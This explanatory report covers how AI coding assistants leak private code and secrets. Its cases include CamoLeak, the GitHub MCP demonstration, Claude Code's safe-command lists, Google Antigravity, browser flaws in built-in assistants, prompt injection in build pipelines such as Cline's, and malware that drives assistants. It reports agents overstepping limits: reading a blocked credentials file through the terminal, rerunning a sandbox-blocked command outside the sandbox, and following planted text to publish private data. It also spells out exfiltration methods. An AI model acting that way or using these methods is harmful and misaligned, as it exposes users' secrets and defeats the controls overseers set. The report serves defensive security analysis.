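Omer Mayraz, a researcher at Legit Security, found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it to GitHub through the vulnerability-reporting platform HackerOne. Legit Security published his account, *CamoLeak*. He put instructions for Copilot in a hidden comment in a pull request's description. The repository's owner received the usual notification, without the hidden text. When another user opened the pull request and asked Copilot to explain it, Copilot followed the instructions.

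As with Duo, the assistant had the permissions of whoever was asking, so a victim's Copilot could open private repositories that Mayraz could not. In the first version of his attack, Copilot encoded the contents of a private repository in a link, which the victim had to click. Loading an image from his own server would have made the click unnecessary, but the content security policy blocked it.

Mayraz got past this by having GitHub sign a set of harmless image addresses in advance, one for each character he might need. In the hidden instructions, he then asked Copilot to display these images in the order that spelled out the private text.

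A signature shows that GitHub has approved a single image address, but it does not control the order in which a page loads approved images. If a page loads the images for K, E and Y in that order, whoever runs the server behind them learns the word "key", although none of the three addresses contains anything private. Camo hid the victim's browser from Mayraz's server, as designed, but Mayraz could still see the sequence of requests.

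GitHub's 2017 assumption was still literally true, because Mayraz did not know the stolen text when he obtained the signatures. He didn't need to, since Copilot could read the text and choose the matching images. By following the planted instructions, Copilot did what a script would have done, though the policy would have blocked an actual script.

Mayraz demonstrated two thefts. In one, he obtained the description of an unpatched security flaw from an issue in a private project. Such a description can be as valuable as a password because it tells an attacker how to break into the software before its makers fix it. In the other, Copilot searched the victim's entire codebase for keys to Amazon's cloud service and leaked the result. The method uses one image per character, so it suits keys and short documents much better than whole repositories. This limitation matters less when the assistant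 can search for the few lines worth stealing.

Legit Security rates the flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 9.6. GitHub told Mayraz that it had fixed the flaw as of August 14, and the findings became public on October 8.

CamoLeak is not known to have been used to steal data from real users. Neither Mayraz nor SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* mentions any victims, and the private repository that Mayraz shows belonged to his employer. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets*, an entry in a database of AI harms, labels the case an "AI incident", but its AI-generated explanation cites only proof-of-concept attacks. A real attack would have been hard for a victim to notice, because the instructions and the images were both invisible and the victim's browser contacted only GitHub.

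### What the removal of images achieved

According to Mayraz, GitHub fixed the flaw by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. SecurityWeek reports less specifically that GitHub told him it no longer allowed Camo to be used to leak user data. Both can be true, because a chat that loads no images makes no requests to Camo.

This fix doesn't require anyone to tell safe addresses from malicious ones, and it works even when the model follows a planted instruction. It would also block any new trick with signatures or approved domains that relied on loading an image in this chat window.

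The fix did not address other attacks Mayraz had demonstrated, such as making Copilot recommend a malicious software package to another user, which requires no image. Links also remained a risk, because a content security policy restricts what a page loads by itself but does not stop a user from clicking a link to another site.

Users could no longer see diagrams and screenshots from the web in Copilot's answers. This seems a minor loss, since those answers are mostly text and code, and GitHub did not have to remove images elsewhere on its site, such as in a project's description. The loss would be greater for an agent that builds websites and needs to show its user how a page looks. Such an agent could still display images stored on the user's computer, since these don't require a request to an outside server.

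Such a fix protects only the program that receives it. GitHub dealt with leaks through images in the VS Code extension in 2024, but a year later Mayraz extracted data through images in Copilot Chat on GitHub's website. Other makers have repeated the mistake independently. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* reports that Rehberger tried an old demonstration on Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, and it worked right away. VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* describes the flaw in another VS Code extension, and Eclipse Foundation's *[Eclipse Theia] Data Exfiltration via Markdown Image Rendering in AI Chat* is a request for a CVE number for the same problem in the Theia editor. The makers of Amp and Continue fixed the flaw.

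### Choosing which addresses may load

A maker that wants to keep remote images can load them only from a list of approved domains. This stops the simplest attack, in which the image sits on the attacker's own server, but it fails when an approved domain relays requests, as Google Analytics, Gravatar and Camo all did in different ways. Each was on GitHub's list for an ordinary reason. To trust a domain, a maker would have to know every feature of every service on it, and GitHub admits that it had not known about Gravatar's substitute pictures.

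Redirects can also defeat a check that looks only at the first domain, because many reputable sites have addresses that immediately forward the visitor elsewhere. Browsers are supposed to apply a content security policy to every step of a redirect, but GitHub learned from a bug report that some checked only the first. OpenAI also objects to strict lists of allowed sites because they produce so many false alarms that people learn to click through the warnings.

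OpenAI's rule applies to the exact address instead of the domain. A crawler, a program that collects public web pages, records addresses without access to any user's conversations. The agent may load an address automatically if the crawler has already recorded it. An address newly made up to contain Ana's password won't be in the crawler's records, so the agent has to look for another source or the user gets a warning. For cases where a model follows planted instructions, OpenAI describes showing the user the information that would be sent and asking for confirmation, or blocking the transfer.

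This rule stops private text from being sent inside an address, but it doesn't fully stop the method behind CamoLeak. Rehberger described that method in 2023, and he notes that OpenAI also acknowledges it in its paper on the rule. Someone with a large website probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough for one to stand for each letter and digit. With thousands of pages, each request could stand for a whole word.

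Rehberger suggests that an agent should not visit the same address twice in one session, or should reuse a stored copy instead of asking the server again. Without this restriction, 36 addresses can spell out a text of any length. If each address works only once, they can still arrive in about 2<sup>138</sup> different orders, enough to encode about 26 random letters and digits. The restriction would therefore prevent an attacker from stealing a source file but not a typical password. In practice, the attacker would get less, because requests don't always arrive in the order the program sent them.

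Rehberger also worried that not every developer at OpenAI would know about the protection and use it. OpenAI described its rule in January 2026. In August, Cyber Security News' *OpenAI Codex Desktop App for macOS Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Inject Indirect* (2026) reported CVE-2026-14898, a flaw in OpenAI's own coding app. The app automatically loaded remote images in the model's answers, so attackers could plant instructions that used the images to send data out.

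The safest default for a coding assistant is to load no remote images and to show a link's full address before opening it. Users who want an image can still click to load it, but the click protects them only if they can recognise private data in the address. This is difficult when the data is encoded, and impossible when it is conveyed only by the order of several harmless addresses.

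## Leaks through tool calls and connected services

An assistant that loads no images can still send data through its tools. Many tools contact other computers in normal use, and the user or the assistant's maker has usually permitted them in advance. An attacker who can steer the assistant may therefore not need to break into anything to get data out.

### How a permitted action carries data out

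When an agent fetches a web page, it can leak private text in the URL, as it can when loading an image, so even a tool meant only for reading can send data. A browser operated by the agent can leak data the same way, and also through the forms it fills in and the scripts it runs from web pages.

Name lookups are harder to notice. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as github.com into the numeric addresses computers use to find each other. A domain's owner chooses which server handles lookups for names under it. If a program looks up a name that starts with private text and ends in the attacker's domain, the attacker's server receives that text, even if the program never opens a website there. A name can hold about 250 characters, which is enough for most keys.

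The agent can also write to a place that others can read, as Ana's agent did when it posted its review as a public comment. The attacker then needs no server, and the agent contacts only a service that the developer uses every day.

### The GitHub MCP demonstration

GitHub's MCP server is a program that gives an assistant tools for working on GitHub, such as reading issues and opening pull requests. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, 2025) showed how an outsider could use these tools against their user. The researchers, from the Zurich firm Invariant Labs, connected the server to Anthropic's chat program Claude Desktop, using a test account that owned a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories.

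They planted their instructions in an issue on the public game. The issue said the game's author deserved more recognition and asked for the README, the file that introduces a project to visitors, to describe the author and list their other projects. Willison says attacks on such a set-up don't need to be particularly sophisticated.

The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, a new model at the time, to look at the game's open issues. The agent listed the issues, read the planted one, opened the private repositories and wrote what it found into a pull request on the public game. Anyone could read the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

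GitHub had good reason to allow each of these calls. Issues on a public project are open to everyone. The agent used the user's access token, and the user may read their own private repositories and propose changes to their own game. In another case, the user might have wanted all three calls, for example to copy a function from a private project into the game. The calls caused harm only in combination, because they copied text from a private repository into a public one at a stranger's request.

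Milanta and Beurer-Kellner call their finding a critical vulnerability affecting the server, but they also write that the server's code is not at fault. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, also reports that the attack used no bug in the server. The server checked that the token permitted each request, but it had no way to distinguish the user's requests from the stranger's, because both arrived with the same token. The fault was in giving one agent, in one session, the stranger's text, access to the private repositories and permission to publish.

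The researchers conclude that GitHub cannot solve the problem by itself with changes to the server, but such changes can still make the attack harder. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* mentions a proposed filter that would show the agent only text from people who can already change the repository. The filter would have stopped this demonstration, but it would also hide most bug reports from outsiders, which are often the reason for asking an agent to review the issues.

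In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a check to the version of the server that it hosts. The server blocks any tool call that involves a public repository and contains a credential, though most users can override the block. This check would not have protected the user in the demonstration, since a salary doesn't look like a credential, and GitHub acknowledges that other private data can still leak.

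Invariant proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. In the demonstration, this rule would have blocked the agent as soon as it moved from the game to a private project. It would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories, such as changing a library and the program that uses it. The rule wouldn't have helped Ana, because her planning note was in the same folder as her public code.

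A token that covered only the public game would also have prevented the leak, and the user's request needed no wider access. The researchers recommend limiting access this way, but they find ordinary tokens too rigid and suggest software that applies rules to each call while the agent works. Invariant sells such software. An ordinary token seems good enough for a task as narrow as reviewing one project's issues.

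### Exits on a list of safe actions

In the Invariant demonstration, the user could have refused the tool calls, because Claude Desktop asks for approval before each one by default. Other assistants don't ask before actions that their maker considers harmless, so if the maker misjudges an action, the assistant can leak data through it without the user's knowledge.

Claude Code had such a mistake in 2025. It read project files without asking and normally asked before running a command, but it ran a short list of commands without approval. Rehberger found the list in the program's code and asked Claude whether any of the commands could be abused. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* reports that Claude picked out four network utilities for looking up a server or testing whether it responds, all of which perform name lookups. In his demonstration, instructions in a source file got the agent to take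 a key from the project's settings and look up a name containing it, without asking for approval.

Claude refused when Rehberger's instructions asked for the settings file directly, so he disguised the request. It also refused to contact domains known for security testing, but accepted an ordinary domain he owned. An attacker would presumably have chosen an ordinary domain anyway.

Rehberger reported the flaw on May 26, 2025, and suggested taking the four utilities off the list. Anthropic told him on June 6 that it had fixed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-55284. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, attributes it to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and gives it a severity of 7.1. Claude Code updates itself by default, and Anthropic later forced users still on old versions to update.

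A similar mistake affected Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages, which could contact certain sites without asking. One was Hugging Face, where people share AI models, and the approval covered the entire site, including files that anyone can upload. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316*, an attacker who got instructions into the context could make the tool request the attacker's own files there and use those requests to secretly send out private data.

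OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists every version from 0.2.54 up to 2.1.163 as affected. Anthropic fixed the network utilities in version 1.0.4, so the Hugging Face approval, which was on a separate list, was already in place then and remained for many versions afterward. Red Hat rates the flaw's severity at 5.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database rates it at 9.1, mainly because Red Hat considers the attack difficult and assumes that a user has to do something first.

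### The browser in Google Antigravity

Antigravity is a code editor from Google with a built-in agent. The agent can hand tasks to a second agent that operates a browser, which is useful for checking how a new website looks. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a demonstration from late 2025 in which credentials were leaked through this browser.

The user wanted to connect an application to an Oracle business program and gave the agent a link to a guide found online. Halfway through, the guide instructed the agent, in one-point type too small to notice, to collect code and credentials, supposedly for a tool that would help with the integration. Gemini, the model behind Antigravity, put both into a web address and had the second agent open it. The attacker could then read a log containing the code and the keys to the user's Amazon cloud account.

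Two safeguards should have prevented this. By default, Antigravity doesn't let the agent read files that the project has told Git to leave out of its history, which included the file with the credentials. When the file-reading tool blocked access, Gemini printed the file with a terminal command. This worked because the setting restricted only that tool, and the operating system still let the agent's commands read the file.

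The other safeguard was a list of sites that the browser was allowed to visit. Google's default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it. The site may have been on the list because developers use it to test their programs, but an attacker can also use it to collect stolen data.

PromptArmor used the settings that Antigravity recommends during installation, which let the agent decide when a person should review its plans and commands. The attack also required the browser feature to be on. The firm says it found three more ways to get data out without the browser.

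Google warned new Antigravity users that data could leak. PromptArmor took this to mean that Google already knew of the problem, so it published its findings without first reporting them privately. The warning is weak protection because Antigravity's Agent Manager lets people run several agents in the background and check on them only occasionally. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, June 2026) describes another way to leak data from Antigravity, which combined the terminal, the browser and images in the chat. The attack's instructions were in a web page's title, disguised as a damaged log with recovery steps.

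### Web pages that reach the agent's computer

Unlike the Antigravity demonstration, where the model had to follow planted text, a flaw in Cursor's cloud agents let a web page attack the agent's container directly. The container is an isolated environment on a remote server, where the agent runs instead of on the developer's machine. A program inside it accepted commands for the agent without checking who sent them. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-61613 Detail* (2026), a malicious page open in the agent's browser could connect to this program and run code.

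The container kept the attacker away from the developer's own computer, but the page could still reach the repository contents, credentials, and GitHub access tokens that the developer had given the session. Cursor fixed the flaw on March 31, 2026, by requiring authentication, and the public entry followed on July 15 with a severity of 7.7. Users didn't have to install anything because Cursor's service runs the container, but anyone who might have wanted to replace their tokens as a precaution didn't learn of the flaw until three and a half months after the fix.

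On October 29, 2026, Forever Security published flaws in the browsers built into five products, under the name EMBRACE. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, explains that an ordinary browser treats every page as potentially hostile. It doesn't let a page run commands on the computer or a local file read other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows. The makers of the five products had loosened their browsers' restrictions so that an agent could preview a project or read a tab's contents, and the researchers found a way around one of these rules in each product.

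In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a local web page could read files anywhere on the disk. In the researchers' scenario, a developer asks the assistant to set up a project that looks like a dull financial report. The assistant follows the README and offers a link to a page in the project, and the developer clicks it. Nothing visible happens, but on Forever's test machine the page collected and sent out server login keys, settings files with credentials, and tokens for npm, a large collection of JavaScript packages.

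Codex did not restrict such pages. VS Code and Claude Desktop limited them to the project's folder, but the limit did not apply to a background script that the page could start. The attack works without the model disobeying anyone, because the model offers a link that the project's notes call for, much as Claude Code followed the setup notes in 0DIN's demonstration.

A different flaw in Cursor let a web page pass text straight into the field where the user writes to the agent. The researchers' page showed a button labelled "Start setup" with a command for the agent behind it, and one press of Enter approved the command. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command at first, but the agent then ran it again outside the sandbox, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The test only opened a calculator, but a real attacker could have started any program with the developer's privileges. Whether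 the attack worked depended on which model the agent used.

In GitHub Copilot, a page could make the address bar show GitHub's login address while the attacker's page was on the screen. This takes no data by itself, but it could persuade a user to type in a password. The state of the fixes at the end of October, as KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) gives it, was mixed:

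| Product | What a page could do | Reported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Get the agent to run a command | September 10 | Fixed October 1, without a public advisory |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address | After GitHub's own fix | Fixed October 13 in version 1.1.29 |
| Codex | Read any file | July 27 | Not fixed; OpenAI told The Register it was working on it |
| VS Code | Read any file | September 10 | Not fixed; Microsoft declined the report |
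| Claude Desktop | Read any file | July 23 | Anthropic declined the report but accepted a matching one from another firm a day later; unclear whether fixed |

Microsoft and Anthropic declined the reports because users had already agreed to trust the project's folder. This reasoning has some merit, since a trusted project can usually run code that reads the same files. But both companies had built a limit that kept local pages inside the folder, which makes little sense if trusting the folder was meant to give access to the whole disk. A developer who clicks on a report also expects to view a page, not start a program. Until there are fixes, KIberblick advises opening unfamiliar local pages in an ordinary browser, which restricts them much more.

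Forever sells software that monitors AI agents, so it benefits from alarming findings. It tested the attacks on its own machine, and neither Zorz nor KIberblick reports any victims.

### What approval prompts can catch

The usual safeguard against harmful tool calls is to ask the user for approval first. According to DevClass, the MCP specification states that a person should always approve tool calls. The prompt typically names the tool and shows the proposed action, such as the command the agent would run or the text it would post.

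A careful user could have stopped the GitHub attack this way. The request to open a private repository should have seemed odd to someone who had asked about a game in a public one, and the text of the pull request included the user's own salary. But the prompts appear one at a time, and each shows a call that might be reasonable on its own. The user has to remember where the text in the pull request came from, because the prompt doesn't mark which sentences are private.

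A user who chooses "Always Allow" for one pull request, perhaps one that corrects a spelling mistake, also approves every later pull request without a chance to check it. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner write that many users already choose this option and stop watching what the agent does. DevClass attributes this to confirmation fatigue: a prompt protects only people who check its details, and checking every call becomes a burden when an agent makes many of them.

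No one knows how many users approve by habit. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the EMBRACE research, told Zorz that refusing to trust a project makes the assistant unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". His claim and Invariant's reference to "many users" are impressions, and both come from firms that sell other safeguards. The products are better evidence. Google recommends letting the agent decide when to ask, and it built an inbox for agents that run unattended, which suggests it doesn't expect people to read every command.

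One compromise is to let the agent read freely and ask only before it writes. This would have exposed the GitHub attack at the last step, when the agent asked for approval to open the pull request. It fails for tools that send data while reading, such as web requests and name lookups, and both of Claude Code's lists of safe actions had flaws involving such tools. Writing to a local file can also leak data, as in Marzouk's schema attack, and The Hacker News notes that agents approved writes inside the project folder by default.

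It makes more sense for the agent to ask for approval only when a call could send data to a new destination or make it public, and to show the full text that would leave. Users would then see fewer prompts and have more reason to read them. The attacker must also be unable to influence the prompt. In Cursor, the web page had prepared the request so that the user only needed to press Enter. Approval should cover only what the user saw. If a sandbox blocks an approved command, the agent should have to ask again before running it without the sandbox, because the command would then have far greater access.

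## Assistants in build pipelines and in the hands of malware

Approval prompts only help if someone reads them, and usually nobody is there to do so when a build pipeline runs. A build pipeline is a series of jobs that a server runs automatically, such as testing each proposed change or publishing a new version every night. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions, where a file called a workflow lists the steps of a job and the events that start it.

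Pipelines hold powerful secrets because they act on the project's behalf. To publish a release, a job must log in to the marketplace that distributes the software, and anyone who steals that login can send malware to every user who installs updates. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) cites the security firm Socket, which says more than 500 GitHub accounts had been adding secret-stealing workflows since October 7. Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories* seems to describe the same campaign and attributes it to compromised accounts. Neither firm attributes it to an AI assistant.

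Many projects now run agents in their build pipelines to sort issues, answer questions or review pull requests. Such an agent can meet all of Willison's conditions for theft, because its job has access to secrets, it reads text from strangers, and it posts replies in public. An attacker can often start the agent by opening an issue, without waiting for a developer to prompt it.

### The April 2026 findings

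In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan showed that three widely used agents could leak their pipelines' secrets this way. He found the first flaw himself and confirmed the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his write-up.

| Agent | Text it read | Secrets exposed | Where they appeared | Vendor's response |
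|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Comment on the pull request, and the job's log | Rated it 9.4 (critical), blocked one command, added a warning to the documentation, paid $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Title, text and comments of an issue | Gemini API key | Public comment on the issue | Accepted the report, paid $1,337 |
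| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | File in a pull request | Closed the report, reopened it, called the flaw a known limitation, paid $500 |

Claude Code presented the stolen keys as a security finding in its review. Anthropic blocked the command Guan had used, but he points out that another command gives the same result. Anthropic also said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which is a serious limitation for a program that reviews other people's changes. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that run on a pull request from a fork, the personal copy from which outsiders usually propose changes. An outsider could therefore use this attack only on projects that had overridden the default. Guan says such projects exist but doesn't say how many.

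The Gemini agent's instructions contained safety rules. According to a Register report copied by ThreatCluster, the researchers overrode the rules by adding a fake section of "trusted" content to the issue.

Copilot was the hardest to attack because GitHub had added three defences outside the model. The first removed secrets from the environment of the commands Copilot ran, but those commands could still read the secrets from the program that started them. The second scanned Copilot's changes for credentials but missed them because they were encoded. The third was a firewall that blocked most websites but had to allow GitHub, where Copilot then published the file. This attack needed a person to assign the issue to Copilot, but that person would have seen only a harmless request.

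GitHub told Guan that it was exploring ways to restrict access to the secrets. According to daily.dev, none of the vendors published an advisory or requested a CVE number. These were demonstrations, and Guan reports no victims.

### How many pipelines are exposed, and who attacks them

Guan and his collaborators then searched for the same weakness on a larger scale. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu et al., 2026) describes a program that copies workflows into private test repositories with fake secrets and tries to hijack the agents there. The program found 4,174 hijackable workflows among 112,568, or 3.7%. The total seems to include workflows without any agent, so the share among those with one is probably higher.

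The program could revise its planted text after each failure. In a closer test of nine combinations of workflow and model, covering three workflows, it got around all the defences after an average of two to six attempts. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are older than those that resisted almost all attacks in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*. But that study only replayed fixed texts.

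Real attacks seem to be rare. The 43 that the study replayed came from a search of 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, which is about one attack per 3.3 million items. More than half were aimed at an agent that the project itself ran, usually to sort issues. Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets, and 19 of the 43 targeted projects of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

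In July 2026, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report for Gemini CLI with a hidden comment addressed to the agent that finds duplicate reports. The attacker named the agent's actual command tool and asked the agent to copy the job's GitHub token, in disguised form, to a place where a later step might publish it. The attacker must have read the project's public workflow file first.

The study doesn't establish whether any of these attacks worked on the live agents. On November 10, 34 of the 43 texts were still online, some in issues that maintainers had closed but agents can still read. The count is a minimum because it covers only hidden text and would miss an instruction in a visible title, like the one Guan used against Claude Code.

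### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Code answered new issues. The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) how the workflow could let a stranger publish new versions of Cline.

Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The workflow pasted the issue's title into the prompt, and the agent had permission to run commands. The maintainers had restricted the job's GitHub token, so the only secret the agent could access directly was their Anthropic API key. But the agent's job shared a cache of downloaded components with the job that published a test version every night. An attacker who controlled the agent's job could plant altered components in the cache, and the publishing job would run them with access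 to the publishing tokens. Those tokens also worked for Cline's regular releases.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted title every time. He reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and tried three more times to reach the company, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the workflow the same day.

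Cline then told Khan that it had revoked all its publishing tokens, but it had deleted the wrong token for npm. On February 17, someone used the exposed npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says the company published a corrected version about eight hours later. The security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline says the attack did not affect the version for code editors, which most people use.

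The damage was small. Researchers at the security firm Endor Labs told The Hacker News that OpenClaw isn't malicious and that the package didn't start OpenClaw's background service. No one has reported stolen user data. But the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that steals credentials.

The token probably leaked through the issue handler. Cline's post-mortem traces the vulnerability to prompt injection there, according to a summary by Plushcap, and Khan calls it the most obvious path. He had noticed nightly jobs failing between January 31 and February 3 in a way that suggested someone had tampered with the cache. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says an outsider came across Khan's test before he published it and used it against Cline.

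The AI agent let an outsider begin the attack on Cline just by opening an issue. Tampering with a cache and stealing tokens are old techniques, but an outsider normally has to get code into the project or take over a maintainer's account before using them.

### Permissions for agents in pipelines

Guan recommends treating an agent like a new employee and giving it only the tools and secrets its role requires. An agent that sorts issues has to read them and add labels, so it needs neither a command line nor a token that can change code. He wants projects to list the permitted tools, since a list of forbidden ones will always miss something. Fendley and colleagues found that lists of permitted commands can fail too. The Gemini workflow they examined allowed only a few commands, for tasks such as displaying and searching files, and these were enough to find the key. Denying the agent access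 to the key is more reliable.

A read-only token stops a hijacked agent from changing the project, but the agent can still reveal anything the token lets it read. *GitInject* (2026), a study that tests such attacks on live pipelines, describes an issue containing instructions for an agent to list its owner's private repositories in its reply. As with the GitHub MCP demonstration, the token should cover only the repository the agent works on. *GitInject* also notes that GitHub's standard step for downloading a project into a job leaves a copy of the token in the project folder, where the agent can read it, though one setting prevents this.

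Jobs that strangers can start should contain no secrets except the key for the model, which the agent can't work without. Using a separate key with a low spending limit would limit the financial loss if it were stolen. A project can also let only its own members start the agent. This would have protected Cline, but it removes much of the purpose of an agent that answers strangers' issues. If a member has to approve each run, a stranger may still be able to edit the text after the approval and before the agent reads it.

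The Cline incident shows that separating the secrets isn't enough if the jobs share something else, such as a cache. Khan advises against using a cache in any job that can publish releases, even though builds then take a few minutes longer. He also recommends publishing test versions under a different name with their own tokens, so that a stolen test token can't be used to publish a regular release. Cline has since removed the cache from its publishing jobs and switched to short-lived credentials for npm.

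The remaining measure is to split the work into two jobs. The agent runs in the first job, without secrets or write permission, and passes its result to the second. The second job, which contains no model, checks the result and posts it with a token that the agent never sees. For an agent that sorts issues, the second job can accept only labels from a fixed list and discard everything else. This is safer than scanning the result for credentials, which failed for Copilot when the credentials were encoded.

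The second job must not rely on the agent's result alone to open a security gate, because a stranger may have written that result. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines 1,033 AI-assisted actions (ready-made steps for workflows) and warns that a stranger's influence can pass through the agent's answer into later scripts. Eight of the 43 real attacks tried to forge an agent's verdict. One, in a Microsoft project, tried to make the agent that sorts issues report that the issue had passed its security check.

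A fixed list of allowed outputs doesn't work for code reviews, which are free text. A person can approve each review before it appears, but on a busy project this causes the same fatigue that makes approval prompts unreliable. For public projects, it is easier to keep secrets and other private data out of the reviewing agent's job. The agent then can't reveal any in its comments, though the comments may still be wrong or manipulated.

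### Malware that gives the assistant orders

Malware can also use an assistant already on the victim's computer. This happened in August 2025 to users of Nx, a tool for building large software projects. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) puts Nx's weekly downloads at about 4 million, while CyberInsider puts them at 4.6 million.

The attack on Nx also began with a title in a pipeline, but no AI agent was involved at that stage. According to BeyondMachines, the developers added a flawed workflow on August 21, and the attacker exploited it with a specially written pull request title to steal an npm publishing token. Unlike the prompt injection at Cline, this kind of flaw has a reliable fix, as SQL injection does.

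On August 26, the attacker used the token to publish eight malicious versions of Nx, which stayed online for about five hours. Installing any of them ran a script that looked for GitHub and npm tokens, server login keys, API keys and cryptocurrency wallets. SecurityWeek reports that the script then uploaded what it found to new public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts. Anyone who found these repositories could download the secrets. The next morning, GitHub disabled the ones it knew of.

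Hackernoobtips, a less established source, reports that the leaked material included more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files. kfchou's *s1ngularity* describes a second wave in which attackers used leaked tokens to make victims' private repositories public, so some victims may have had their source code exposed as well as their secrets.

The script also checked whether the command-line assistants Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q were installed. If so, it started them with an option that turns off approval prompts and asked them in plain language to look for valuable files. StepSecurity called this the first known case of attackers using developers' AI assistants in an attack through a software package.

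Ordinary malware usually searches for a fixed list of file names. An assistant can work from a description, so it might recognise a password in a file the attacker never thought of. The malware also needs less search code, which gives security software less to detect, and a program the developer installed on purpose does the searching. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* quotes a researcher who compares this to "living off the land", the practice of attacking a computer with trusted tools already on it.

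The assistants probably added less than the headlines suggest. The script was already running with the victim's privileges, so the assistants gave it no new access, and many developers keep tokens and keys in standard places that any script can check. The published totals don't separate what the assistants found from what the script could have collected without them.

A model's resistance to prompt injection offers little protection here. The malware entered its request where the user normally would, rather than planting it in a file or web page, so the model could detect the misuse only from the request itself. Removing the option to skip approval would make this misuse harder, but developers need that option to run agents unattended, and the malware could still search the files without an assistant.

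In a later incident, attackers tampered with the assistant itself. On October 29, 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a backdoored copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The backdoor affected Windows and macOS users who installed or updated the extension from there during that time. An Anthropic employee said the copies on the company's official channels were safe. A tampered assistant is hard to notice because users expect the real one to read their files, run commands and send code over the internet.

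## Private code and secrets that return in suggestions

The attacks described so far take data from a victim's computer, account or build pipeline. If a company used private code to train a coding assistant's model, the assistant could also reveal that code to someone who has no access to any of these.

### How a model memorises a secret

In training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text and code. It mostly learns general patterns, but it can also memorise some passages well enough to reproduce them exactly. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a string as extractable if the model produces it when given the text that surrounded it in the training data. A programmer whose code closely resembles a file from the training data could therefore receive a password from that file as a suggestion.

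Passwords and keys get into training data because programmers write them into public code. Huang and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories, with thousands of new ones appearing every day. They also cite evidence that larger models memorise more, that longer prompts draw out more memorised text, and that models are much more likely to memorise passages repeated in the training data. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that code models had memorised licence texts, documentation and common control statements, but also some unique snippets. A model can therefore reproduce a key that appeared in only one file, though it is more likely to reproduce an example key from a popular tutorial.

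A secret in a suggestion may come from the assistant's context rather than from memorised training data. If Ana's assistant has read the settings file with her mail password, it may copy the password into new code. Nobody else sees that copy unless she publishes the code, whereas a model that has memorised a password could suggest it to anyone who uses the model.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes a way to tell whether a model recalled a code from training or copied it from the prompt. The researchers plant invented codes in the training data and later prompt the model with the same text, with the code removed or replaced. A model that still gives the planted code must have recalled it, while one that gives the replacement has copied it.

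### The first extraction studies

In *CodexLeaks*, Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023) tested Codex, the model that then powered GitHub Copilot. OpenAI's present coding agent, also called Codex, is a much newer system. The researchers wrote 512 prompts, most of them unfinished code such as a user's name followed by an empty password field, and collected five outputs for each.

A statistical filter reduced the 2,560 outputs to 1,443 that the model might have memorised. The researchers then searched GitHub for these and kept the 124 that appeared there between 1 and 100 times, since a string that appears more often is unlikely to be private. They checked these by hand and confirmed 43 leaks, or 1.7% of the original 2,560 outputs.

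Most of the leaks were personal data such as email addresses and dates of birth. Only four belonged to the study's category of secrets: two passwords or similar codes, a private key and an item of biometric data. Niu and colleagues did not try to log in with any of them, so it is unknown whether they worked. One of the passwords looks like a hash, a scrambled form that a thief can't use directly to log in. GitHub told the researchers that people can ask it to remove private content from its site, but did not respond to the findings about Copilot's model.

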